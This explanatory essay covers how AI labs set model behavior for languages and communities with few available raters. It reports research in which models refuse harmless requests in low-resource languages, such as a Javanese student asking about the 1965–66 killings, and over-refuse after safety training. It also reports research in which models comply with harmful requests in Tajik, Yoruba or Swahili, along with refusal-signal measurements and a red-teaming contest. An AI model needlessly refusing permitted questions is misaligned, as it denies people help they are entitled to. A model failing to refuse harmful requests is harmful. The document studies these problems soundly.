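# Specifying model behavior for communities with almost no available raters

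## Why some communities have almost no raters

A company that builds a language model decides much of how the model behaves in advance, such as whether it answers or declines, warns or reassures, and uses a first name or a title. It does this with written rules, judgements from people who read the model's answers, and tests. All of these depend on finding people who know what a good answer would be. For English or Mandarin, that is mostly a matter of money. For thousands of other languages, and for many regions, religious minorities and subcultures, the company may find five such people, or one, or none. It then has to decide what the model should do based on what very few members of a community say, and sometimes without hearing from any.

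### How a laboratory sets behavior

The *behavior specification* is the written set of rules and defaults for how a laboratory's model should act. The laboratory's staff write it, sometimes after consulting outsiders, and most of it is general. For example, a rule that the model should treat the dead with respect means little in a particular place until someone who knows the place explains what respect requires there.

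To train a model to follow its rules, the laboratory relies on *raters*, people who judge, rank, correct or write answers to guide or test the model. OpenAI's *Government of Iceland*, a case study of a project to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, describes one common procedure. The model produces four answers to a prompt, and a tester picks the best and edits it into an ideal answer. The edited answer becomes an example for the model to imitate. The tester's choice is recorded as *preference data*, which show that the tester preferred one answer to each of the other three. Laboratories commonly use preference data to fit a scoring program that predicts which answers raters would like, and then adjust the model until its answers score well. A rater's judgements, including mistaken ones, therefore affect answers to many prompts the rater never saw.

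Raters also do much of the work in the next stage, testing. Somebody has to write the prompts, decide what counts as a passing answer, and either grade the answers or check another model's grades.

If nobody from a community takes part at any of these points, the model still answers that community's questions, and how it does so is its *default behavior*. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, point out that models learn most of their languages early, from large mixed collections of text, while laboratories do the later safety training predominantly with English data. A model can therefore write a language quite well but by default behave in ways that people elsewhere approved. Current tests are poorly suited to detecting this. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with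 a scoring method, and found that nine of the ten that measure general ability concentrate on languages with few resources, but only seven of the 27 that measure safety do.

### A baby in a pram

A *norm* is a shared expectation in a community about what people may say or do. OpenAI's Icelandic case study includes a good example. In a sample exchange, the user asks in Icelandic whether it is common in Iceland to put babies down for a nap outside in a pram. The model replies that it is, especially in spring and summer, that many parents think the fresh air is good for babies, and that one should watch the weather and dress the child for it. OpenAI uses the exchange to illustrate grammar, and the corrected version fixes some endings and spellings without changing the substance.

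A rater from a city where people would call the police about a baby left alone on the pavement might well read the same answer as encouraging neglect, mark it down, and prefer one that tells parents never to leave an infant unattended outdoors. Even a careful rater could do this, because the norm is sound where they live but doesn't fit Iceland. If enough preferences like that went into training, the model would start lecturing Icelandic parents about an ordinary habit.

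Looking up the facts only partly solves the problem, because facts alone don't determine how the model should behave. An outsider could know that babies in Iceland nap outdoors, which plenty of people have written about, and still want the model to attach a stern warning.

The correction in the exchange is to grammar, which also hints at how raters spend their time. As long as a model makes mistakes in a language, the few people who can read that language will probably spend much of their time on those mistakes and less on whether the answer was a decent thing to tell somebody.

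### Text, specialists and people free to rate

A *low-resource language* has little digital text, few language tools or few available specialists. The term is loose, which matters because a community can be short of one of these and well supplied with another. Mustafa and Wu distinguish scarcity of data, evaluation (nobody has built tests for the language) and institutions (little research infrastructure, little capacity to label data, and few community members helping to build tests). For setting model behavior, a more useful distinction is between shortages of text, of specialists and of people available to rate.

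Models learn a language from text, and the amount of text available follows wealth more closely than number of speakers. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, while the languages of poorer countries have little text online even when hundreds of millions of people speak them. Bengali, for example, has about 230 million native speakers, but researchers commonly class it as low-resource.

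Specialists are the linguists who can describe a language, the engineers who speak it, and the policy staff who can tell what a rule would mean to the people who use it. In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (2026), Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria, surveys a decade of work on low-resource languages. Marivate recounts that the teams that labelled data between 2014 and 2018 were small, sometimes with one person per language, and that the work later stayed concentrated among a small pool of multilingual academics. The demands on these specialists have also grown. Researchers could once get a rough idea of a translation system's quality by scoring it automatically, but judging whether an open-ended answer is culturally appropriate takes someone with deep knowledge of the place, not just the ability to read the language.

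An available rater reads the language comfortably, has a device and an internet connection, can follow the instructions, has hours to spare, lives where the laboratory or its contractor can legally pay them, and is willing to judge how others should speak and behave. All the available raters for one community make up its *panel*.

Shortages of text, linguists and raters do not always occur together. A small religious community in an English-speaking country has plenty of text and doesn't need a linguist, but it may have no members on any laboratory's rater panel. A language with a few hundred elderly speakers may have a dedicated linguist and a good dictionary, but no speakers who want to spend an afternoon comparing chatbot answers. Spending money to collect text would not help specify norms for either community.

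According to Marivate, Africa has 2,144 languages, of which at least 150 have some speech recognition system. A major benchmark covers 64, and a regional language model serves 20, or just under one percent. Marivate counted each of these groups separately, so the smaller ones are not necessarily contained in the larger ones. Coverage is similarly low in other regions. A large Southeast Asian project covers 36 of an estimated 1,300 indigenous languages, and benchmarks for the indigenous languages of the Americas together cover fewer than 25 of more than 1,000. None of these figures measures how many raters are available. A language can appear in a benchmark because two graduate students translated it, which does not mean it has a panel of raters.

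Marivate calls the general problem the Annotation Scarcity Paradox (annotation is the labelling and judging of text, including rating). It is defined as the "structural friction" that arises "when the technical capacity to produce and scale NLP models outpaces the human infrastructure" needed to evaluate them authentically (NLP, or natural language processing, is software that handles human language). That infrastructure includes available annotators, deep linguistic expertise, the participation of communities, and what Marivate calls epistemic governance, or whose knowledge matters. Marivate has, by Marivate's own account, worked in African language technology for years and draws mostly on African evidence, so it is more a reasoned expectation than a finding that the same pattern holds elsewhere. But the mechanism is simple. Adding a language to a model takes computing power and whatever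 text exists, while checking how the model behaves in that language takes people, whose number doesn't grow when the model does.

### Millions of speakers, a handful of readers

The shortage of raters is only partly due to small numbers of speakers. Social media companies faced the same shortage years earlier, when they needed people to judge posts in languages their staff could not read. Two cases from that period show how a language with many speakers can end up with very few raters.

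Facebook's operation in Myanmar is probably the best-known example. Reuters, in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), found that in 2014 the company had one content reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. A second started in early 2015, and during that year the number reached about four, split between Dublin and Manila, for 7.3 million active users in Myanmar. English speakers in Manila had been handling Myanmar content. One person who worked there recalled that when a post might be hate speech in a language the team couldn't read, they would say so and leave the decision to Facebook. Software did not make up for the shortage of reviewers. Facebook's translation feature rendered a Burmese post that called for killing every member of a minority as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Translation software has improved enormously since then.

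Some 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, fled a military crackdown and ethnic violence in Myanmar, and a United Nations investigator said that people had used Facebook to incite violence and hatred against them. It is hard to know how much difference more reviewers would have made. Facebook conceded in *Update on Myanmar* (Su, 2018) that it had been "too slow". It had more than 60 Myanmar language experts reviewing posts by June 2018 and reported 99 that November (Facebook, 2018).

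So the number of reviewers rose about 25-fold in three years, while the number of people who speak Burmese can hardly have changed. Myanmar, a country of some 50 million, already had plenty of speakers, but Facebook had not hired them. Location also affected who Facebook could hire. Reuters learned that its contractor, Accenture, had persuaded it to move the work from Manila to Kuala Lumpur because Burmese recruits were easier to find there. Jobs in Ireland required permission to work there. Victoire Rio, who led a Myanmar technology watchdog, explained in Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy* that most reviewers in Ireland therefore came from the diaspora and often had not lived in Myanmar since the internet became common. Rio also reported a visible increase in moderation errors in the third quarter of 2018, just as the team was growing. This is one observer's impression,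 not backed by a count, but it is a reason not to judge how well a company understands a place by the number of speakers it hires.

Quechua, a group of indigenous Andean languages, has around 10 million speakers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organization, studied how platforms moderate content in Quechua, Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili and Tamil. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) found that one major company had brought in indigenous-language moderators only a few years earlier. They could not establish who had handled Quechua posts before then. Some large platforms have a few Quechua speakers cover all varieties of the language, although some varieties differ greatly.

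Those moderators worked from rules that the companies had written in English, translated into Spanish, and then tried to apply to Quechua. The rules often didn't fit the language. In *Our Content Should Be Treated Differently* (Thakur 2026), one moderator says that hatred in Quechua takes the form of a phrase or a whole concept, whereas the company was looking for words. When a post was plainly abusive but contained no listed term, she and her colleagues had to write a report explaining why it resembled a violation in Spanish. Elswah and colleagues add that moderators in these languages had little power to change the policy, even when they were the company's only experts on the language. The company therefore had a few people who knew the norms, but it gave them no way to put that knowledge into the rules.

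Some of this evidence is thin. Thakur's account of moderation rests on 15 interviews, with some participants recruited through others, so it is much better evidence of how the rules came to be applied to Quechua than of how often they failed. The accompanying survey gathered only 161 Quechua-speaking social media users, even though a Peruvian organization helped to run it. Of these, 137 had at least a university degree, so the people who were easy to reach were not a cross-section of Quechua speakers.

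For the other languages in the study, hiring requirements unrelated to knowledge of a community's norms also shrank the pool of moderators. Applicants to moderate Kiswahili had to pass an English test, and Tamil moderators had to understand English, partly so that they could read the policies. Contractors for Kiswahili hired in the country where they had an office, to avoid visas, so Kenyans did most of the work and Tanzanians little of it, although Tanzania has the larger Kiswahili-speaking population. A laboratory that recruits raters through similar firms should expect similar results. Elswah and colleagues note that moderation workers increasingly label data for automated systems, including language models.

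### The language commitment of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, a coalition of 60 signatories set out to address the shortage of text and tools. It included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and the OpenAI Foundation, as well as governments, funders and research groups such as Masakhane, a network that works on African languages. Their statement, published by the Gates Foundation as *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, sets a five-year goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages today's models serve poorly to use AI in their own language and voice.

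It has four workstreams. One builds shared, openly licensed language data, and another builds assessments and benchmarks to measure progress. A third turns the data into models and applications that any developer can use. The last works on reaching people safely, with practices that protect privacy, consent and data sovereignty, which is a community's control over its own data. None covers who decides how a model should behave once it works in the language. Data sovereignty comes closest, but a community could control all its data and still have no say in a model's behavior, including whether it jokes about the community's elders.

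The omission is understandable, since a model that garbles a language is useless however appropriate its behavior is otherwise. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, relays the foundation's example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who says that her water has broken, which the model translates into English as her throwing water away. Better data should fix that error, but it would not show what a stranger may properly ask a pregnant woman. This gap may still close. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) leaves the coalition's governance and detailed workstreams to be developed over the following year, and whoever builds the benchmarks will have to decide what counts as a right answer. Small communities have a further reason for concern, because a goal stated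 in billions of people rewards work on large languages, and a language with 40,000 speakers makes up about one part in 85,000 of that goal.

### Four raters and a name

The running example is an invented community of 40,000 speakers. A laboratory that wants to consult them has found four people able and willing to rate. It asks them whether the model may write the name of a person who has recently died, and three say no while one says yes. The example is based on a real custom. Many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities in Australia avoid the name of someone who has died, for a time that varies from place to place.

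Ordinary limits can reduce a community of 40,000 people to four raters. Suppose 24,000 of them are adults, and a third of those read and write the language with ease, since most people only speak it. That leaves 8,000. If a quarter of those can follow instructions in the laboratory's working language, 2,000 remain. If one in ten of these has a reliable internet connection and free hours, there are 200, and if one in fifty of those hears about the work and agrees to do it, there are four. The community and the fractions are invented. None of the fractions is unusual on its own, but each skews the panel towards people who are schooled, bilingual or online.

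The question will come up in ordinary use, such as when someone asks the model to draft a funeral notice for the local radio station, tidy up a family history, or summarize a week's news that includes a well-known singer's death. The fourth rater may come from a district with a different custom, may have given the custom up, or may have been thinking of someone who died twenty years ago. Until the laboratory acts on the four answers, the model will keep putting the dead person's name in the first line, as obituaries in widely spoken languages do.

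## Deciding which rules need local judgement

The model in the example already has a default answer to the question about the dead person's name, and to nearly everything else the community might raise. Four raters can correct only a few of these defaults, so the laboratory should first identify which ones are probably wrong. It can do much of this before taking up anyone's time.

### How English training reaches other languages

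A multilingual model learns from text to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways across languages, so a question about how to poison a neighbor produces partly the same internal activity in Spanish as in English. Safety training changes what the model does when that activity appears, so it also refuses in Spanish, even if all the safety examples were in English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that refusals depend on much the same internal signal in every language where a model refuses reliably, but that Yoruba speakers got little protection.

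The carry-over is weaker in languages the model knows less well. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, put harmful requests to Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, in five languages. It failed to refuse 4.9% of them in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because Ivanova counts every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, even a useless one. But the order of the languages is still informative. The model did far worse in Tajik than in Belarusian, even though Tajik has more native speakers (8.4 million against 5.1 million). Belarusian has more language technology and is closely related to Russian, which models know well.

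### The refusal signal in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues published the most detailed measurements for languages of this kind in August 2026, in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They took an English collection of requests that a model should decline and produced two versions of it in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For the literal version, native speakers corrected Google Translate's output. For the localized version, the same speakers rewrote each request as a local person would put it, keeping the harmful intent.

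They then looked inside the models instead of relying on the answers. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the prompt into a long list of numbers. Oppong and colleagues averaged these lists over harmful English prompts, averaged them again over safe English prompts, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference, $r_{\text{Eng}}$, is the English refusal signal. The same subtraction for harmful and safe prompts in Hausa gives $r_{\text{Hau}}$, and the share of the English signal that Hausa retains is

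$$100 \times \frac{r_{\text{Hau}} \cdot r_{\text{Eng}}}{r_{\text{Eng}} \cdot r_{\text{Eng}}}$$

A score of 100 would mean that harmful intent shifts the model as far in the English direction when the request is in Hausa as when it is in English. A score of zero would mean no shift in that direction, and a negative score would mean a shift in the opposite direction.

Roughly halfway through the network, 11 of the 12 model-language pairings retained less than 10%. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. For literal translations, six of the 12 pairings had negative values.

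Localizing the prompts made little difference to these scores. The Swahili score for Llama went from 27.3% to 27.7%, and within each language the literal and localized signals pointed in almost the same direction. They are similar partly because both calculations subtract the same safe prompts. Still, most of the English signal was already missing from the plain translations. A laboratory that finds this pattern has a general problem with how its model handles the language, and asking raters about their customs will not fix it.

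What the low scores mean for behavior is less clear. The models gave standard refusal phrases a probability of only about 1%, but native speakers who read the outputs also found repetition, copied prompts, sudden switches into French or Chinese, and broken Amharic script. A model with these problems may fail to refuse because it can't write a proper sentence. In at least one case, though, Mistral complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili. Oppong and colleagues tested only small models, of seven to eight billion parameters, and describe their evidence as correlational. They also had no comparison language in which refusals are known to work, so the share a well-protected language would retain is unknown.

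### Where preference training does transfer

Other experiments look much more encouraging. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, took two Llama models that no longer refused harmful requests and trained them on preference data in which a refusal always ranked above a harmful answer. They tested the models in 12 European languages, including six they class as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). Training on 2,889 examples, all in English, cut unsafe answers in those six languages from 69% to 9% in the larger model and from 59% to 3% in the smaller one.

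Examples in all 12 languages brought the larger model down to 0.8%. That run used 12 times as much data, so its advantage may not come entirely from the mix of languages, and the smaller model did slightly worse with the multilingual data (6%). After English-only training, the smaller model often stopped answering in the user's language, with drops of nearly 40% for Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English counts as safe on the test but is of little use to somebody who reads only Slovak.

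Three papers from 2024 suggest that training in one language carries over to others to some extent. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* found that English preference data reduced toxic output in other languages, but less so in those that use a different script or are less related to English. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* found that English-only preference training improved answers in languages absent from the training, but it measured general quality, not safety. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* found that the amount of text a model had seen in each language best explained the differences in transfer. It recommends training in the target language, especially where text is scarce.

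That last finding reconciles most of the evidence. Slovenian is low-resource by European standards, but models have been trained on much more of it than Twi. Preference training adjusts how a model acts on distinctions it can already make, so it can do little in a language where the model barely distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones. Polish would have been a useful comparison for Oppong and colleagues. An ordinary Llama model of the size they studied gave unsafe answers to only about 2% of harmful Polish requests in tests by Krasnodębska and colleagues.

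How much translation affects safety depends on the model as well as the language. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested newer open models in up to 60 languages. On a set of harmful requests, Olmo 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 0% in English and an average of 13.7% in translation. Llama 3.3 did worse in English (13%) than in translation (5.3%), and Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS stayed near or below 1% throughout. A gap reported for last year's model may therefore have closed in this year's, or a new one may have opened, so a laboratory has to measure its own models.

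Laboratories' published results don't settle which rules need local judgement in small languages. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety tests for its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, but all seven have huge amounts of text.

These experiments all measure whether a model declines things that nearly everyone thinks it should decline, so more carry-over is better. For a custom such as avoiding the names of the dead, more carry-over could make matters worse, because the English habit would carry over too.

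### What a translated test cannot catch

The usual way to test a model in a small language is to translate an English test. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies, selected from about 1,500 records, and concluded that such tests represent culturally rooted harms poorly. One reason is that translation often changes the meaning when a harm depends on several elements of a sentence together, so the original label no longer fits.

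A translated test also contains only what its English authors thought of. In the review's most striking example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B recommended toxic local products in Hausa as safe for people. An English test is unlikely to include questions about those products. The same model gave unsafe answers to only about 0.5% of translated harmful requests in the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues. Both results can be true, because the person asking about a household product has no bad intent for the model to detect, and the failure is a false statement about a local fact.

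Adding local details to a translated test helps somewhat. Neuwinger and colleagues turned harmful requests into templates and filled the gaps with either generic terms or real local groups, events and institutions. With the wording otherwise fixed, the two versions caused failures about equally often, but fewer than half of the behaviors that failed did so in both. A laboratory that ran only the generic version would get a similar overall score but miss many of the failures.

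Lemofouet and colleagues found few safety tests for African languages compared with other multilingual regions. Their review covers only work published in English, and it is not wholly independent of the study by Oppong and colleagues because the two share several authors. A laboratory could reuse the *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, as a first check before using any rater's time. However, Swahili and Hausa make up 55% of the benchmark, and a language with 40,000 speakers is unlikely to be included in any test of this kind.

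### Refusing harmless requests and flagging ordinary speech

A model can also fail a community by being too cautious. Lucas (2026) describes a Javanese-speaking student who asks about the mass killings of 1965–66 in Indonesia and gets a refusal, while an English speaker who asks the same question gets a thoughtful answer. Lucas calls the combination of weaker protection and needless refusal a "Dual Curse". The example doesn't show how common such refusals are.

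To measure needless refusals, Neuwinger and colleagues paired their harmful requests with harmless ones in nearly the same words. GPT-OSS-20B refused between 32% and 45% of the harmless versions, depending on the test. But when safety experts who spoke the languages reviewed a sample, they agreed with the "harmless" label only 65% of the time. If that proportion held throughout and the model refused every disputed prompt, then at the 32% refusal rate it might have refused nothing that the experts considered harmless. At the 45% rate, it would still have refused about 10 of every 65 requests they considered harmless, or 15%. The model probably does refuse some requests needlessly, but how many depends on who judges them, and the study had only one or two experts for each language it checked.

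Correcting one error can easily cause the other. When Neuwinger and colleagues trained a small Olmo model on examples of refusals and harmless answers, unsafe answers on one multilingual test fell from 21.5% to 4.3%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 28.4%. A further round of preference training lowered those refusals only to 19.8%. Leading models now seem to balance the two better. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but this may not hold for a language nobody tested.

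Subcultures face a related problem even when the model handles their language very well. Many queer people greet each other with, or call themselves by, words that began as insults. Outsiders and automated filters may learn these words mostly from abusive writing. A filter that processes only the message, with no information about who is writing to whom, has little basis for telling a friend's joke from a threat. Raters from outside the group may make the same mistake, as they might with the Icelandic baby in its pram, and pass it on to the model through their labels. The Quechua moderators faced the reverse problem when they found hatred in whole phrases while their company searched for single words.

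Dialects and mixed speech raise a similar difficulty. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that many Africans ordinarily switch languages within a conversation, although safety researchers often study the practice as a form of attack. A filter that learned to treat switching as suspicious would flag normal conversation. The review also covers work on Singlish, the everyday English-based speech of Singapore, which borrows from several other languages. A filter trained on Singlish and on local categories of harm outperformed commercial moderation tools on 17 tests, while adding crudely translated training data made it worse. This is good evidence that local data helps. But the comparison, as the review reports it, doesn't separate abuse that the commercial tools missed from harmless Singlish that they flagged. A laboratory worried about silencing people would need a separate figure for how much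 harmless speech was flagged.

### Sorting the rules

These failures call for different remedies, and only some of those remedies need a community's judgement about its own norms. Before approaching any rater, a laboratory can sort the rules in its behavior specification into three groups.

The first group contains rules that hold everywhere, such as the rule against helping someone poison a neighbor. If the model breaks such a rule in Hausa, the laboratory needs to fix the model's training with more Hausa text and safety examples. It also needs a Hausa speaker to check that the test prompts make sense, but not to judge whether the rule is right.

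In the second group, the rule applies everywhere, but its wording or the facts it depends on are local. "Warn people about dangerous products" works in Hausa as long as the model knows which local products are dangerous. The model also needs to know emergency numbers, polite forms of address and the names of groups that people commonly demean. A clinic, a dictionary or a local newspaper can supply much of this, and a single well-informed speaker can often supply the rest.

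The third group contains rules where the norm itself may differ between communities. To identify them, the laboratory can ask whether a thoughtful member of the community might want the model to act differently even if the rule were perfectly translated and every fact were correct. They plainly might for naming the dead, napping in a pram and using a reclaimed insult. If no answer from the raters could change what the laboratory would do, the rule belongs in the first group, no matter how strongly people feel about it.

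There is some precedent for asking local people to help with the sorting. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and label the harm in each. A harm was "global" if people everywhere would recognize it, and "local" if recognizing it took cultural or historical knowledge. One local example asks why the Badjao, an indigenous people of the Philippines, should not be educated. Of 7,419 prompts, 34% were labeled local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. English had 42%, so "local" does not just mean "foreign to Americans". Because the speakers chose which prompts to write, the percentages don't show how much harm is local in ordinary use.

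The "local" label also covers both the second and third groups. An outsider may need to learn who the Badjao are, but nobody needs to consult them about whether the model should help argue against educating their children.

Work on local examples may even help with the first group. When Aakanksha and colleagues trained a model using only local harms in the safety data, harmful answers to global prompts fell by 78%, compared with 66% when they used only global harms. GPT-4 judged the answers, and human reviewers of a sample found roughly twice as much harm as it did. It is too early to plan around the difference, but raters' work on local cases probably helps with other cases too.

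The laboratory's staff will make mistakes in sorting. Putting a settled rule in the third group wastes a few minutes of a rater's time, but if they put a contested norm in the first group, nobody from the community will ever be asked about it. They should therefore put doubtful rules in the third group.

### Ranking what remains

Even a short third group will usually be too long for four people. A simple way to order it is to multiply the harm from a wrong default by the chance that the default is wrong. In the table, the laboratory staff in the running example score harm from 0 to 10, accounting for how often the question comes up, and estimate the chance of error before any rater has answered. All the numbers are invented.

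| Question | Default behavior | Harm if wrong | Chance it is wrong | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May the model write the name of someone who died recently? | Puts the name in the first line | 8 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| May it retell a story that people tell only at certain ceremonies? | Retells it for anyone who asks | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| May it discuss a woman's pregnancy with a male relative? | Answers plainly | 6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
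| May it use an old insult that young people now use as a greeting? | Refuses or adds a warning | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| May it joke about elders? | Jokes mildly | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The staff can only guess the chances, but they can base their guesses on evidence. Published descriptions of the community may mention a custom of avoiding names, or neighboring peoples may have one. The staff can also give the model the same request in English and in the local language. If both answers follow the same convention, and societies are known to differ on that convention, the staff have reason to suspect the default.

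A laboratory can check how much the order depends on any single guess. If the chance of error for names is really 0.3, that question's priority falls to 2.4, which puts it second, so the laboratory would still ask about it early. The insult's rank is less stable. Staff gave it a harm of 3, perhaps because a needless warning seems a small nuisance to outsiders. Someone who gets that warning every time they write to a friend might say 6, which would double the priority to 3.0 and move the question from fourth place to second. Outsiders probably underrate this kind of harm, so a laboratory should let a rater review the harm column before it fixes the order.

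Multiplying harm by the chance of error can also rank rare but severe harms too low. A default with a harm of 10 and a 5% chance of being wrong scores 0.5 and comes last in this table, below jokes about elders. It makes sense to ask raters about any default that could cause grave harm that is hard to undo, such as publishing something sacred that the community keeps secret, whatever its score. If the raters never reach a question, the default stands for now, and the written rule should record that nobody from the community has confirmed it.

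The table's biggest weakness is that outsiders wrote its first column. A norm that no one at the laboratory has heard of gets no score, however much harm the model does by breaking it. So the first question to ask each of the four raters may be what is missing from that column.

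## Choosing who speaks for the community

The four raters in the running example are on the panel because the laboratory could find them. Nobody in the community chose them, and they may know no more about mourning than their neighbors do. A laboratory that can search more widely has four main sources of judgement: volunteers who answer an open call, local people it pays to rate, existing community institutions, and experts such as linguists, health workers or elders.

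| Source | Main cost | What it knows | Who is usually missing | Authority it can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open volunteers | Outreach, checking, high turnover | Everyday life among those who turn up | People without free time, internet access or an interest in technology | They speak as members, for themselves |
| Paid local raters | Wages, contracts, training | Everyday life, and what the laboratory wants from an answer | People the laboratory cannot reach or legally pay | Very little, since an employer chose them |
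| Community institutions | Long negotiation, and some loss of control | Agreed custom, and whom to ask | Dissenters and people on the margins | The most, within their own field |
| Experts | Good pay, or a small share of a busy person's time | Many cases, and the reasons behind a rule | The people whose lives they describe second-hand | Knowledge, but not consent |

In practice the sources overlap. Iceland's volunteers worked with a government-backed company, and Google offered its experts pay or certificates. The knowledge and authority columns are still worth keeping separate, because a person can know a norm well and have no right to decide for everyone else that a company should build it into a product.

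### What an open call brings in

An open call can attract volunteers from many countries. In Aya, a year-long project by the AI company Cohere, volunteers wrote prompts and ideal answers in their own languages and corrected one another's work. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,997 registered users in 119 countries and 204,114 finished examples in 65 languages.

Aya's contributors were very unevenly spread across languages, with a median of 15 per language. In 12 languages, the five most active people wrote everything, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single person did. Both have more than ten million speakers, so even a widely spoken language can have very few contributors. Aya also relied on contributors to review others working in the same language, which hardly works where there is only one. One volunteer misunderstood what a prompt was and submitted 3,684 examples in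 English, Somali and Arabic that used extracts of text instead. In a language like Kurdish, which ended up with 79 examples, the same mistake could have spoiled the whole dataset.

About 68% of the registered users were men, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. This skew may do little harm when the task is to explain photosynthesis in Igbo, but it is a serious weakness when deciding whether the model may discuss a woman's pregnancy with a male relative.

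Volunteers also leave. On average, they contributed on five days. The Burmese group began with 35 motivated people but stopped when civil war broke out. Organizing unpaid work also takes effort and money. Cohere had to build a platform and recruit widely, and its first login system required an account that few people in some countries had. Mailing a thank-you T-shirt to Palestine would have cost $294.

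Volunteers bring commitment and have some freedom to argue. The Telugu organizer made sure that the data included a traditional form of poetry that chatbots barely knew. Several contributors wrote examples with their grandparents. Others disputed the coordinators' views on which varieties were languages and which were dialects, an objection that a contractor's employee might not have raised.

An open contest is another way to recruit. According to the GSMA, 320 participants in the contest for the African safety benchmark mentioned earlier submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make models misbehave, and about a tenth passed the checks. The scoring rewarded cultural specificity, but the judges were language models, so contestants had an incentive to write what a model would recognize as African.

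### Hiring raters

Online platforms can supply very large numbers of paid workers. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) report in *Power to the People?* that more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries helped to label the image dataset ImageNet. That supply is available for few small languages. In *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, Linzen and Oseki (2018) recruited unpaid volunteers on Facebook for a study of Hebrew and Japanese grammar because paid platforms had too few speakers of either language. A laboratory that needs raters for a language with 40,000 speakers will have to hire them through somebody local.

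Paying raters lets people who can't afford to volunteer join the panel, and makes it reasonable to ask for dull or repetitive work. It also gives raters a reason to give the answer they think the client wants. Low pay makes this worse, and Marivate describes how the safety work behind global models relies on poorly paid workers in Africa and elsewhere who have no say over the result.

### What Iceland learned

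In May 2022, Iceland's president and its minister of culture led a delegation to American technology companies, offering them the Icelandic data and software that the state had paid for. The most successful meeting led to the project with OpenAI. Vilhjálmur Þorsteinsson, who runs the Icelandic language company Miðeind, assembled 40 volunteers to pick and correct GPT-4's answers.

OpenAI states that this procedure "produces results with just 100 examples", which would make it feasible for languages with very little text. The claim is hard to assess because OpenAI gives no test score and does not define a result. OpenAI contrasts the procedure with an earlier attempt to train GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, which disappointed Þorsteinsson's team. But GPT-4 was a much stronger model that already wrote better Icelandic, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the method from the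 effect of the model. After one round of the volunteers' work, GPT-4 still made mistakes. A hundred corrected answers could plausibly improve how a model uses a language it largely knows, but they are much less likely to teach it a community's norms, since each example touches on one or two at most.

*The Icelandic Approach* (2024), from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, describes the volunteers' round more modestly, as a way to estimate how much effort a small language would need. The work then shifted towards supplying text and testing the models. By September 2024, Iceland had made over four billion words of good Icelandic text available to OpenAI, which used such data in GPT-4 Turbo and later models. Miðeind's benchmarks showed gradual improvement with each update and gave a better idea of what kinds of data helped. The collaboration also exposed a problem with how the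 models split words into pieces, which OpenAI eased in GPT-4o. The ministry gives no figure for what the 40 volunteers achieved.

The shift was sensible for the language itself, but text and grammar tests don't determine whether the model should warn a parent about the pram. The ministry acknowledges this gap and says future work must cover local culture, bias and toxicity. It was preparing a campaign for the public to help decide what counts as toxic speech in Icelandic, arguing that technology companies should not decide this alone.

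In the Icelandic case, institutions could also fund the work and negotiate on behalf of writers, which 40 volunteers could not have done. The government paid the full cost of core projects and half the eligible cost of many commercial ones. Writers worried that a model would copy their books, so the programme reached a compromise with their union under which the shared collection holds manuscripts in fragments of about 500 words, in random order and, by default, without the author's name.

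Institutions can also mobilize people quickly, and they can refuse to share the data they collect. In 2018, as Birhane and colleagues recount, the Māori project Te Hiku recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days. The community then kept the data from companies so that it could control how others used its language.

Unlike most small communities, Iceland has a parliament, universities and a company able to test models. Even there, an official body will not speak for everyone. People who speak Icelandic as a second language make up 18% of the population, and a language authority may not know how they want a chatbot to address them.

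### Google's 155 experts

Google took the expert route in Amplify, a pilot in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda that it ran with Makerere University in Uganda. Rashid, van Liemt and colleagues (2025), in *Amplify Initiative*, describe seven steps:

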